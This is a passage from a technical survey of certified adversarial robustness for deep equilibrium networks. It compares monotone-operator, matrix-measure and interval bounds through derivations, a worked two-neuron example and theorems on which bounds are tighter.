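The left side is at least m‖Δz‖², and the right side is at most ‖Δz‖ · ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖. Dividing by m‖Δz‖ gives ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖, and therefore

L ≤ ‖U‖‖C‖/m

Pabbaraju and colleagues derived this bound. When Δx = 0, the bound gives Δz = 0, so the network has at most one equilibrium for each input. The certified ℓ2 radius is M(x)/(√2·L), as before. Bounding each score difference directly improves this radius, as it does for layered networks.

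The bound above also holds for tanh, because its derivation assumes only that the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1. Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) write that the ℓ2 estimates of Pabbaraju and colleagues apply only to ReLU networks, which is too pessimistic for this bound.

For the single neuron with weight −5, m is 6 and the bound on the change in z is exact. With more neurons the bound can be loose, because m depends on the worst direction in the hidden state, and the input may act in a different one. Suppose two neurons have self-weights −9 and 0 and no connections between them, and the input reaches only the first, with weight 1. The first neuron changes by at most a tenth of the change in the input. But m is 1 because of the second neuron, so the bound is ten times too large.

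### Building and solving a monotone network

Ordinary training would soon move W outside the permitted set, so Winston and Kolter compute W from two unconstrained square matrices A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, as in the Cayley transform, so it contributes nothing to vᵀWv. Therefore vᵀ(I − W)v = m‖v‖² + ‖Av‖², which is at least m‖v‖². Conversely, every W that satisfies the condition can be written in this form.

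The permitted matrices can have large norms. For example, the matrix W with rows (0, −10) and (10, 0) has spectral norm 10, far above the limit of 1 in the simple condition. But W is skew-symmetric, so I − W is strongly monotone with m = 1.

Winston and Kolter used m = 1 in all their experiments because accuracy hardly changed for m between 0.01 and 1. The bound contains 1/m, so a larger m helps certification if U and C stay fixed. However, training can compensate by changing U and C, so a hundredfold increase in m need not make the bound a hundred times smaller.

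Repeatedly applying the network's own equation may fail to find the equilibrium. For the single neuron with weight −5 and x = 6, the solution is z = 1, but starting from 0 the values alternate between 6 and 0 forever. Winston and Kolter rewrite the equation as the search for a zero of the sum of two monotone operators, one from the linear part and one from the activation. Standard methods then apply. The simplest is a damped iteration, which for ReLU networks is

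z ← Φ((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

Before Φ acts, one step changes the difference v between two states into v − α(I − W)v. This new difference has squared length at most (1 − 2αm + α²‖I − W‖²)‖v‖², which is less than ‖v‖² when 0 < α < 2m/‖I − W‖². ReLU doesn't increase the length, so each step brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor. By the contraction mapping theorem, an equilibrium exists and the iteration converges to it from any starting point.

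The damped iteration can be slow. With the skew-symmetric matrix above, α must be below about 0.02, and if both neurons stay active, reducing the error a hundredfold takes over 900 steps even with the best α. Winston and Kolter therefore prefer Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every α > 0 and typically takes fewer steps. It requires the inverse of I + α(I − W), which they compute for convolutional networks with a Fourier transform.

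During training, the solver stops once the relative change in z falls below 1%. The margin at x is computed from an approximate equilibrium, so a sound certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

### From norms to matrix measures

The Euclidean condition is one case of a more general one. The matrix measure of W, for a chosen norm, is

μ(W) = limit of (‖I + hW‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0

The matrix measure of W is how fast I + hW starts to stretch vectors as h rises from zero. If W points every vector back towards the origin, then I + hW shrinks vectors for small h and the measure is negative. The measure never exceeds the norm of W, which cannot be negative.

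| Norm used for vectors | Matrix norm of W | Matrix measure of W |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Largest singular value | Largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest row sum of absolute entries | The same, except that each diagonal entry keeps its sign |

In the ℓ2 case, strong monotonicity with modulus m means that μ(W) ≤ 1 − m. With the largest possible m, 1 − μ(W), the ℓ2 bound becomes ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ(W)), which is the simple bound with μ(W) in place of ‖W‖.

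In the ℓ∞ case, the only difference between norm and measure is in the diagonal of W, which contains each neuron's effect on itself. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, a), the norm condition is |a| + |b| < 1, which permits a bounded diamond of values. The measure condition is a + |b| < 1, which permits an unbounded wedge: b can be as large as we like if a is negative enough. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, interpret the condition in terms of neurons. The connections to a neuron from the others must have a total strength below 1 plus the neuron's self-attenuation, −W_ii. (They call these connections outgoing, but row i of W contains the weights arriving at neuron i.)

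The weaker condition is enough because the equation z = N(z) has the same solutions as its averaged form, z = (1 − α)z + αN(z), for every α above zero. The contraction theorem therefore only needs the right-hand side of one of them to bring states closer together. The averaged form meets this requirement more easily as α shrinks, and in the limit as α approaches zero, the requirement is that the measure is below 1.

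Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ condition implies the other. The skew-symmetric matrix with entries of ±10 has ℓ2 measure 0 and ℓ∞ measure 10. Conversely, if the only connections run from one neuron to 25 others, each with weight 0.9, the ℓ∞ measure is 0.9 but the ℓ2 measure is 2.25.

### NEMON and its ℓ∞ bound

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues call their design a non-Euclidean monotone operator network, or NEMON. It requires an ℓ∞ measure below 1. They prove its Lipschitz bound with a general theorem about perturbed equations, but a shorter argument works for these networks.

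Suppose the input changes by Δx, and let i be the neuron whose value changes most. Its activation has slope at most 1, so the value entering it must change in the same direction by at least |Δz_i|. That change has three sources:

- The neuron's effect on itself contributes exactly W_ii|Δz_i|, sign included.
- Each other neuron j contributes at most |W_ij| · |Δz_i|, because no neuron moved further than neuron i.
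- The input contributes at most ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖.

Adding these gives |Δz_i| ≤ μ(W)|Δz_i| + ‖U‖‖Δx‖. Neuron i changed the most, so ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δx‖/(1 − μ(W)), all in the ℓ∞ norm.

The published bound uses μ⁺, the larger of μ(W) and 0, in place of the μ(W) in this bound. The general theorem limits the sensitivity to the state and to the input separately, so a negative measure doesn't tighten its bound. Both bounds are sound, and they differ only when the measure is negative. For the neuron with weight −5, the shorter argument gives the exact value 1/6, while the published formula gives 1.

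The condition becomes easier to meet if neurons may have different scales. Give neuron i a positive weight η_i and measure its changes in units of η_i. The ℓ∞ measure becomes

μ_η(W) = max over i of (W_ii + sum over j ≠ i of |W_ij| · η_j/η_i)

Returning to the ordinary ℓ∞ norm at the input and output introduces the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest:

L ≤ (η_max/η_min) · ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ_η⁺)

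This form appears in the 2022 paper by Jafarpour and colleagues. The original NEMON paper instead includes the weights in the norms of U and C, which gives a bound that is never looser and can be tighter.

The ratio can make the bound much larger. Consider a layered network with two hidden neurons in sequence, z₂ = max(0, x) and z₁ = max(0, 5z₂), whose output is z₁. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, which is also the product of the layer norms. The measure is below 1 only if η₁ is more than five times η₂. A ratio of 10 gives a measure of 0.5 and a bound of 20, which is the smallest bound that any ratio gives and four times the true constant.

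For training, Jafarpour and colleagues write W in terms of an unconstrained matrix T. With equal weights,

W = T − D + γI

where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of |T|. Row i then contributes γ + T_ii − |T_ii| to the measure, which is at most γ. Training can use any T, and choosing γ < 1 guarantees a unique equilibrium. For unequal weights, the off-diagonal entries should be T_ij · η_i/η_j. The 2022 paper prints the inverse ratio, which satisfies the condition for the weights 1/η_i instead of η_i. This leaves the weight ratio unchanged, but code that uses the individual weights has to allow for it.

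The network finds its equilibrium by the averaged iteration

z ← (1 − α)z + αΦ(Wz + Ux + b)

The largest step size for which the theorem guarantees convergence is α = 1/(1 + s), where s is the absolute value of the most negative diagonal entry, or zero if there is none. With this step size, each iteration multiplies the error, in the weighted norm, by at most 1 − (1 − μ_η⁺)/(1 + s). For a weight of −5 and x = 6, α is 1/6 and the method moves from 0 to the solution, 1, in one iteration.

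The averaged iteration needs no matrix inverse. When training on CIFAR-10, NEMON took 10 steps on average to find an equilibrium, compared with 5 for Winston and Kolter's network with Peaceman–Rachford splitting. Each pass through the training data was still faster for NEMON, at 75 seconds compared with 102.

Some methods need more computation but avoid using ‖U‖ and ‖C‖ as separate factors in the bound. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) describes ReLU by polynomial equations and inequalities, then uses polynomial optimisation to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from input to scores in any ℓp norm. In *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022), Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues judge the 2021 paper's semidefinite programs too demanding to run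 during training.

### The mixed monotone bound

A Lipschitz bound puts the same limit on every neuron's change, up to the weights η_i, even if the input barely affects some neurons. An interval bound computes separate limits for each neuron. For an equilibrium network, this means finding a box of hidden states that contains the equilibrium for every input between x_lo and x_hi.

The first step is to separate increasing from decreasing influences. Write U as U⁺ + U⁻, its positive and negative entries. Write W as P + N, where N contains the negative entries off the diagonal and P contains everything else, including the whole diagonal. Jafarpour and colleagues then solve a network of twice the size:

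z_lo = Φ(P z_lo + N z_hi + U⁺x_lo + U⁻x_hi + b)

z_hi = Φ(P z_hi + N z_lo + U⁺x_hi + U⁻x_lo + b)

The first equation finds a neuron's lower limit by setting every other neuron to whichever of its limits pushes this one down, which is the lower limit if the connecting weight is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. The neuron's own value is always set to its lower limit, even if its self-weight is negative, because it cannot be at both limits at once.

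The doubled network has a unique solution under the same condition as the original. Its weight matrix has P in both diagonal blocks and N in both off-diagonal blocks. Each row therefore contains the entries of one row of W, with the diagonal entry still on the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. The ℓ∞ measure doesn't depend on the order of the off-diagonal entries, so it is the same for both networks. If the measure is below 1, the averaged iteration converges for both, with the same step size and the same guaranteed rate.

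The final box contains the equilibrium for every permitted input. This follows from running the iterations for the box and the network side by side, because if the box contains a state before an update, the updated box contains the updated state. Each update preserves containment because a neuron's updated value never decreases when its own current value rises, and P and N account for the signs of all other influences. When the self-weight W_ii is negative, raising z_i lowers Φ(Wz + Ux + b) at neuron i, but the term (1 − α)z_i in the averaged iteration compensates. The overall slope with respect to z_i is then at least 1 − α + αW_ii, which is nonnegative when α ≤ 1/(1 − W_ii). The permitted step sizes satisfy this condition for every neuron.

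By the same argument, it is safe to stop the iteration early if the starting box contains all the equilibria, because every later box then contains them too. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound on the hidden state gives such a box around the equilibrium at x. An iteration that starts from zero has no such guarantee, and a box from an early step may be too small to contain them all.

The final step bounds each score difference over the box, combining the last layer with the subtraction as Gowal and colleagues do in IBP. Jafarpour and colleagues call this difference the relative classifier variable and present it as new.

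Computing the box takes about as much work as two forward passes, each of which takes many steps because it solves for an equilibrium. As with IBP, each run tests only one ε, and the bound treats the neurons as independent apart from each neuron's effect on itself.

### The plain interval equation

A more direct way to adapt IBP is to split W by sign alone, replacing P with the positive entries W⁺ and N with the negative entries W⁻. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, compute interval bounds from an equilibrium equation inspired by IBP, which Jafarpour and colleagues give in this form. The two splits differ only where a neuron has a negative self-weight, in which case the sign-only split uses the neuron's upper limit to compute its lower limit.

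Computing bounds from the plain equation can widen the interval. For z = max(0, −z/2 + x) with x between 1 and 2, the solution is 2x/3, which ranges from 0.67 to 1.33. The mixed monotone bound gives exactly this range, while the plain equation gives 0 to 2, which is three times as wide.

The plain method can also leave the equation without a usable solution. Its doubled matrix moves negative self-weights off the diagonal, where the measure counts their absolute values. The ℓ∞ measure of the doubled matrix therefore equals the norm of W, not its measure, so the method loses the advantage of using a measure.

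For example, suppose two neurons each have a weight of −1 to themselves and 1.5 to each other, and both receive the same input x between 1 and 2. The measure is 0.5, so the network has a unique equilibrium, with both neurons at 2x. The mixed monotone bound gives the exact range, 2 to 4. The plain equation has no solution in which the lower limits are at or below the upper ones. Iterating it from zero gives upper limits of 2, 4, 7.5 and 13.25, and they keep growing indefinitely.

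Wei and Kolter avoid the problem by restricting how the layer is parametrised, and prove that the interval equation then always has exactly one solution. Davydov and colleagues prove that the plain iteration converges when the spectral radius of |W|, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Under this condition, some weights η make the norm of W, and therefore the measure, less than 1, so the mixed monotone bound is also available. The converse is false, as the two-neuron example shows. A network trained only to satisfy the measure condition may have no plain interval certificate, so the plain method's failure on such a network does not show that interval bounds are weak in general.

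### Two meanings of "monotone"

The word "monotone" has two meanings in these methods. A monotone operator satisfies a condition on inner products. An order-preserving map, which many authors also call monotone, satisfies F(a) ≤ F(b) whenever a ≤ b in every component. For functions of one variable, both conditions mean the function never decreases.

In higher dimensions, neither property implies the other. A rotation by 90 degrees is a monotone operator, because the inner product of a vector with its rotated copy is zero. It doesn't preserve order, because it takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) but takes the larger vector (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is smaller than (0, 1). Swapping two coordinates preserves order but is not a monotone operator, because it takes (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the inner product of these two vectors is −2.

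Winston and Kolter's networks use the first meaning of "monotone". NEMON extends it to the ℓ∞ norm by replacing the inner product with a matrix measure. The mixed monotone bound uses the second meaning, with a doubled network that separates influences that preserve order from those that reverse it. This bound needs both ideas, because the measure condition makes the iteration converge and the order argument ensures that the resulting box is sound.

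### How the families overlap

Operator theory provides conditions under which a network with feedback has a finite Lipschitz bound or a convergent interval bound. The resulting certificates are still of these two kinds. The bounds ‖U‖‖C‖/m and ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − μ⁺) are Lipschitz constants and give a certified radius in the same way as any other Lipschitz constant. The mixed monotone bound is an interval bound.

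Davydov and colleagues prove that for layered networks, the mixed monotone bound is exactly IBP. A layered network can be written as an equilibrium network by stacking all its hidden layers into one vector z, with the last layer on top. The matrix W then has the weight matrices between hidden layers just above its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. No neuron affects itself, so the mixed and plain splits are the same. The limits of the first hidden layer depend only on the input, those of the second only on the first, and so on, so substitution solves the doubled equation one layer at a time.

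Every layered network meets the measure condition for suitable weights. If each layer's weight is δ times the next layer's, the measure is δ times the largest norm among the matrices in W, which is below 1 for small enough δ. (The printed proof has 1/δ in place of δ, which would require a large δ.) But the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest then grows exponentially with depth, and the ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound with these weights is always looser than the product of the layer norms, as in the example with two neurons in sequence. The interval part of the theory reproduces a known bound for layered networks.

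*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that Winston and Kolter's monotone-operator networks and several popular layers built to have a limited Lipschitz constant, including AOL, are all special cases of the Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues. A comparison between "Lipschitz" and "monotone-operator" networks may therefore be between two parametrisations of the same class.

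## All the bounds worked out on one two-neuron network

In the paper that introduced the mixed monotone bound, Jafarpour and colleagues compare three bounds on an equilibrium network with two inputs and two neurons. The network is small enough to solve by hand, so a reader can check each bound against the exact answer. The network's equations are

z₁ = max(0, −(1/4)z₁ − (1/4)z₂ + (1/2)x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = max(0, (3/4)z₁ − (1/4)z₂ + x₁ + (1/2)x₂)

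The network has no biases, and C is the identity matrix, so z₁ and z₂ are also the scores of the two classes. Each neuron damps itself. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1.

The paper lets x₁ range from 0 to 1/3 and x₂ from 1 to 2. Its nominal input is (1/4, 3/2), but the calculations below use the midpoint of this box, (1/6, 3/2), because the box is symmetric around it. They first cover ℓ∞ balls around the midpoint, in which each input can change by up to ε, and then the paper's box.

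### The exact radius

While both neurons are positive, ReLU has no effect and the equations are linear. Collecting the z terms on the left gives

(5/4)z₁ + (1/4)z₂ = (1/2)x₁ + x₂

−(3/4)z₁ + (5/4)z₂ = x₁ + (1/2)x₂

and the solution is

z₁ = (3x₁ + 9x₂)/14, z₂ = (13x₁ + 11x₂)/14

At the midpoint the scores are 1 and 4/3. If class 2 is the correct class, the margin is 1/3. More generally, the margin is

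M(x) = z₂ − z₁ = (5x₁ + x₂)/7

Within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the margin is smallest where both inputs fall by ε, so the worst-case margin is m(ε) = 1/3 − (6/7)ε. It reaches zero at ε = 7/18 (about 0.389), where the input is (−2/9, 10/9) and both scores equal 2/3. Both scores rise with both inputs, so neither neuron falls below 2/3 in the ball of this radius. The linear formulas therefore hold throughout the ball, and 7/18 is the exact robust radius.

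### What each bound certifies

For small ε, every bound compared here has the form 1/3 − kε, where k is the rate at which the guaranteed margin falls, so the certified radius is 1/(3k). The exact rate is 6/7.

**Exact output box.** Suppose a method finds the exact range of each score but ignores how the scores vary together. By the formulas above, z₁ can change by (6/7)ε and z₂ by (12/7)ε, so the method gives k = 18/7. No method that only computes separate ranges for the two neurons can certify more than this. Folding the last layer into the score difference doesn't help here, because each neuron feeds only one score.

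**True ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant.** With both neurons active, the larger of the two rates is 12/7. With only one active, the rate is (3/2)/(5/4) = 6/5, so the constant for the whole network is 12/7. The margin can shrink by 2Lε, which gives k = 24/7.

**ℓ∞ matrix-measure bound.** The rows of W give −1/4 + 1/4 = 0 and −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, and the measure is the larger value, so μ(W) = 1/2. Each row of U sums to 3/2. The NEMON formula of Jafarpour and colleagues then gives L = (3/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 3, and k = 6. The simpler formula, which uses the norm in place of the measure, gives no bound because the ℓ∞ norm of W is 1 and the denominator becomes zero.

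**Euclidean monotone-operator bound.** The symmetric part of W has −1/4 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0 and −1/2, so m = 1. The spectral norm of U is 3/2, so L = 3/2. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore (1/3)/(√2 · 3/2), or about 0.157. Because there are two inputs, dividing this by √2 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1/9 and k = 3.

**Mixed monotone bound.** Subtracting the equations for the lower limits from those for the upper limits, and halving, gives equations for the half-widths r₁ and r₂ of the box:

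r₁ = −(1/4)r₁ + (1/4)r₂ + (3/2)ε

r₂ = (3/4)r₁ − (1/4)r₂ + (3/2)ε

The solution is r₁ = (18/11)ε and r₂ = (24/11)ε, and their sum gives k = 42/11.

**Plain interval equation.** The only change is that the self-weights lose their minus signs:

r₁ = (1/4)r₁ + (1/4)r₂ + (3/2)ε

r₂ = (3/4)r₁ + (1/4)r₂ + (3/2)ε

Now r₁ = 4ε and r₂ = 6ε, so k = 10.

| Bound | Rate k | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Share of the exact radius |
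|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6/7 | 7/18 = 0.389 | 100% |
| Exact output box | 18/7 | 7/54 = 0.130 | 33% |
| Euclidean monotone-operator, converted | 3 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 29% |
| True ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | 24/7 | 7/72 = 0.097 | 25% |
| Mixed monotone | 42/11 | 11/126 = 0.087 | 22% |
| ℓ∞ matrix measure | 6 | 1/18 = 0.056 | 14% |
| Plain interval equation | 10 | 1/30 = 0.033 | 9% |

The exact output box and the true Lipschitz constant are reference points, since both are hard to compute for a large network. Of the four bounds that are practical for large networks, the best certifies 29% of the exact radius and the worst 9%.

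### Where the precision goes

The largest loss comes from ignoring how the two scores move together. Lowering both inputs lowers z₂ by (12/7)ε and z₁ by (6/7)ε, so the margin falls only by the difference. A box allows z₂ to fall while z₁ rises, so the two changes add up. This alone makes k three times as large. The Lipschitz certificates have the same weakness.

The bound from the true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is looser by a further factor of 4/3, because it allows z₁ to change as much as z₂, although z₁ can change only half as much.

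The matrix-measure bound of 3 is 1.75 times the true constant. It allows neuron 1 to change as much as neuron 2, and this overestimate enters the result through the weight of 3/4 from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Giving the neurons different weights η lowers L from 3 to 2.88 at best. The best choice, η₂ = 1.2η₁, lowers the measure to 0.375, but the formula also multiplies by the ratio of 1.2, which offsets most of the improvement.

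The mixed monotone bound differs from the exact output box by a single sign. When both inputs rise, z₂ rises and inhibits z₁, so the largest possible changes satisfy

(5/4)Δz₁ = (3/2)ε − (1/4)Δz₂

The mixed monotone equation has +(1/4)r₂ instead, because it combines the upper limit of z₁ with the lower limit of z₂. The equation for neuron 2 is the same. The change of sign alone raises k by nearly half, from 18/7 to 42/11.

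The plain interval equation makes the same mistake with each neuron's effect on itself, so its intervals are about two and a half times as wide as the mixed monotone ones. Wei and Kolter interpret a solution of this kind as IBP applied to an infinitely deep network whose layers share their weights. The half-widths of the two neurons' intervals are both 1.5ε after one layer, 2.25ε and 3ε after two, and 2.81ε and 3.94ε after three. They approach 4ε and 6ε as the depth grows.

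None of these losses comes from ReLU, because both neurons stay active throughout the ball. The mixed monotone box proves this because its lower limits at ε = 7/18 are positive (4/11 for z₁ and 16/33 for z₂). The network is therefore linear on the whole ball, and solving the linear equations gives the exact radius. The box certifies only 22% of the radius by itself, but all of it when combined with this one linear solve. In a large trained network some neurons can usually change state, but each neuron whose state the box settles makes exact verification easier.

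### The larger box from the paper

The input box in the paper is [0, 1/3] × [1, 2], so x₁ can move up to 1/6 from the midpoint and x₂ up to 1/2. The margin (5x₁ + x₂)/7 is smallest at (0, 1), where it equals 1/7. The prediction is therefore robust on the whole box, but none of the bounds proves it.

| Bound | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Exact output box | −4/7 = −0.57 |
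| Euclidean monotone-operator | −0.78 |
| Mixed monotone | −32/33 = −0.97 |
| True ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | −29/21 = −1.38 |
| Plain interval equation | −13/6 = −2.17 |
| ℓ∞ matrix measure | −8/3 = −2.67 |

Even the exact output box fails by a wide margin to certify the classification. The first score ranges from 0.64 to 1.36 and the second from 0.79 to 1.88. These ranges overlap, although the second score is higher at every point in the input box.

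Two pairs of bounds have switched order since the first table. The mixed monotone bound is now tighter than the bound from the true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant because the box is three times as long in one direction as in the other. An ℓ∞ Lipschitz certificate has to cover the square of radius 1/2 that contains the box, while an interval method uses the actual range of each input.

The plain interval equation has also moved ahead of the matrix-measure bound. The shape of the box helps here too, but not enough to explain the change, since without ReLU the interval bound would be −28/9, or −3.11. The deciding factor is that ReLU clips the intervals at zero. The linear formula puts the lower limits at −0.44 for z₁ and −0.67 for z₂, and ReLU replaces both with zero. The upper limits then follow directly:

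upper limit of z₁ = (1/2)(1/3) + 2 = 13/6

upper limit of z₂ = (3/4)(13/6) + 1/3 + (1/2)(2) = 71/24

Putting these back into the equations for the lower limits gives negative values before ReLU, which confirms that both lower limits are zero. Clipping raises the lower limit of z₂ from −0.67 to 0 and lowers the upper limit of z₁ from 2.44 to 2.17. The Lipschitz formula doesn't use the fact that the scores cannot be negative, but adding it would improve the bound only to −2.5.

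This change of order has no practical value. Once the lower limit of the correct score is zero, the interval method cannot certify a positive margin, because the other score's upper limit is never negative. Clipping makes a failed certificate's margin bound less negative, so averaging margin bounds over many inputs could make the interval method look better than it is.

### A discrepancy in the printed interval box

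The preprint by Jafarpour and colleagues prints the output box for the plain interval equation as [0.0342, 1.7265] × [0, 2.1026], but the equation in the preprint gives [0, 2.167] × [0, 2.958] with these matrices. The printed mixed monotone box, [0.3939, 1.6061] × [0.6364, 2.0303], and the Lipschitz constant of 3 agree with the calculations above.

The printed interval box probably comes from a coding error. It matches, to all four decimals, the solution of a slightly different equation that counts each self-weight of −1/4 twice, once with the neuron's lower limit and once with its upper limit. The extra damping narrows the intervals, so the printed box implies a margin bound of −1.73 instead of −2.17.

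The paper's conclusion from the example still holds, because the mixed monotone box lies inside the printed interval box and the correct interval box is even larger. The error makes the proposed method's advantage over the plain interval method look smaller than it is.

The choice of nominal input matters less. At (1/4, 3/2) the margin is 11/28, and the Lipschitz bound for the same input box is −2.61 instead of −2.67. The interval methods depend only on the box, so their results don't change.

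### Why the Euclidean bound does well here

The Euclidean monotone-operator bound gives the best result of the four practical bounds in both tables, even though the perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. This is partly because it uses the signs of the connections between the neurons. The weights 3/4 and −1/4 partly cancel in the symmetric part of W, leaving 1/4 off the diagonal. If both weights were positive, that entry would be 1/2, m would be 3/4 and the Lipschitz bound would rise from 1.5 to 2. The ℓ∞ measure would stay the same because it uses the absolute values of these weights. As a result, the Euclidean bound is about 11% above the true ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1.36, while the matrix-measure bound is 75% above the true ℓ∞ constant.

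The other reason is that the network has only two inputs, so converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides the radius by only √2. Adding inputs that have no effect on the network leaves the ℓ∞ bounds the same, but the converted Euclidean radius becomes 0.157/√d, where d is the total number of inputs. With four inputs it is 0.079, which is below the mixed monotone radius. With 23 it falls below the plain interval radius, and with 784, as in MNIST, it is 0.0056.

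Before computing the bound, we can delete inputs that have no effect. Pixels with small but nonzero weights are harder to remove, and they add to d while contributing little to the norm of U. But a large number of inputs doesn't always weaken the bound. If each of the two original inputs were the average of 392 pixels, the spectral norm of U would fall by a factor of √392. This would exactly offset the larger conversion factor, so the certified ℓ∞ radius would still be 1/9.

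## What theory proves about which bound is tighter

The order of the bounds on the two-neuron network changed with the shape of the input box, so we can't rank them from examples alone. But some comparisons hold for every network, and most of them have short proofs.

An ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound and an interval bound each confine the network's outputs to a box. Under the Lipschitz bound, no score changes by more than Lε, so the box has centre F(x) and half-width Lε. If one bound's box lies inside the other's, the smallest margin over the inner box is at least as large, so the bound with the inner box certifies at least as much.

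### ℓ∞ bounds for layered networks

**Theorem 1.** For an ℓ∞ ball around x, the smallest box containing every output lies inside the box given by the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant.

*Proof.* Every input in the ball is within ε of x, so every score is within Lε of its value at x. The Lipschitz box therefore contains every output, so it also contains the smallest box that holds every output.

In their 2022 workshop paper, Jafarpour and colleagues prove a version for input boxes of any shape, in which the widest side of the smallest output box is at most L times the widest side of the input box. Their proof applies the Lipschitz condition to the two inputs where a score reaches its maximum and minimum.

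The theorem concerns a box that is usually too hard to compute. Mao and colleagues point out that if we treat the score differences as the outputs, the smallest box determines exactly whether the network is robust, so finding it is as hard as exact verification. The intervals we can compute may be wider than the Lipschitz box. In the earlier example, where one layer takes a sum and a difference and the next adds them, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives −4 to 4, while the true Lipschitz constant of 2 gives the correct range of −2 to 2. But the true constant is also hard to compute, so it is fairer to compare two bounds that are both easy to compute.

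**Theorem 2.** In a layered network, the IBP box lies inside the box from the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms.

*Proof.* Suppose every neuron's interval in some layer stays within distance ρ of the neuron's value at x. The next weight matrix multiplies this distance by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is its ℓ∞ norm. ReLU doesn't increase the distance, because its slope is at most 1. Applying this to each layer in turn, starting from ρ = ε, gives the product bound.

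The result also holds if both methods fold the last layer into the score difference. For two layers without activations, we can write the whole comparison on one line:

‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖ |W₂||W₁| ‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ (all in the ℓ∞ norm)

The true Lipschitz constant is at most the factor by which IBP widens the box, which is at most the product bound. IBP can be tighter than the product bound because it keeps a separate limit for each neuron. Suppose two first-layer neurons have row sums of 10 and 1, and the output copies only the neuron with row sum 1. IBP then gives a factor of 1, while the product bound gives 10. IBP's factor can still be larger than the true constant because IBP doesn't account for cancellations between layers.

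### ℓ∞ bounds for equilibrium networks

The ℓ∞ Lipschitz formulas for equilibrium networks also have interval counterparts that are at least as tight.

**Theorem 3.** If the ℓ∞ matrix measure of W is below 1 for some weights η, the mixed monotone box lies inside the box from the matrix-measure bound with the same weights.

*Proof.* The doubled network that computes the mixed monotone box is itself an equilibrium network. If both of its inputs are x, its solution is two copies of z(x). Replacing them with x − ε and x + ε changes its input by ε in the ℓ∞ norm. Jafarpour and colleagues show that the doubled weight matrix has the same measure as W, and splitting U by sign leaves its absolute row sums unchanged. The doubled network therefore has the same Lipschitz bound on its hidden state as the original, so both limits of the box are within ε times this bound of z(x).

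The equation for the mixed monotone box does not contain the weights η, so the box is tighter than the matrix-measure bound for every permitted η. You don't need to search for the best η.

The same argument works for the plain interval equation if the ℓ∞ norm of W is below 1. The equation's doubled matrix has measure ‖W‖, so the plain interval box lies inside the box from the simple Lipschitz bound, ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − ‖W‖). It need not lie inside the matrix-measure box, and on the two-neuron network it was looser than that box for small ε.

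**Theorem 4.** If the measure of W is below 1 and the plain interval equation has a solution in which no lower limit exceeds its upper limit, then the mixed monotone box lies inside the plain box.

*Proof.* Suppose the averaged iteration for the mixed monotone bound starts from the plain box. The two methods differ only at neurons with negative self-weights, where the plain equation computes the lower limit from the upper one. The mixed monotone equation uses the lower limit instead, which gives a value at least as high because the self-weight is negative. The first step therefore never lowers a lower limit or raises an upper one. Because the averaged step preserves nesting, every later box lies inside the one before. The iteration converges to the mixed monotone box, which therefore lies inside the plain one.

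Davydov and colleagues state this result for networks in which the spectral radius of |W| is below 1. Their printed proof assumes that the largest permitted step size is 1, which is true only if no neuron has a negative self-weight, and in that case the two bounds are identical. Starting from the plain box closes the gap.

### Why intervals and ℓ2 bounds have no fixed order

All four theorems are about the ℓ∞ norm. Neither interval bounds nor ℓ2 Lipschitz bounds are always tighter than the other, as two small families of networks show.

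Suppose each layer of a network rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Every entry of the weight matrix has size 1/√2, so IBP multiplies both half-widths by √2 at each layer. After eight layers the rotations add up to a full turn, so the weights together leave the input unchanged, but IBP's box is 16 times too wide. At 20 layers the factor is 1,024. The product of the ℓ∞ norms grows at the same rate, because each norm is √2. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant stays at 1 at any depth, because a rotation has spectral norm 1. Covering the ℓ∞ input ball with an ℓ2 ball loosens the ℓ2 bound by a single factor of √2.

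If all weights are nonnegative, raising an input never lowers any neuron. Each neuron is therefore lowest when all inputs are at their lower limits and highest when all are at their upper limits. IBP computes exactly these two states, so its box is the smallest possible. An ℓ2 bound can be much looser on such a network. If the score difference depends on only one of 784 pixels, converting an exact ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ certifies only 1/28 of the true radius. The product of spectral norms can be far looser still. For the earlier ten pairs of layers that cancel each other out, it was about a million, while IBP gives the correct factor of 1.

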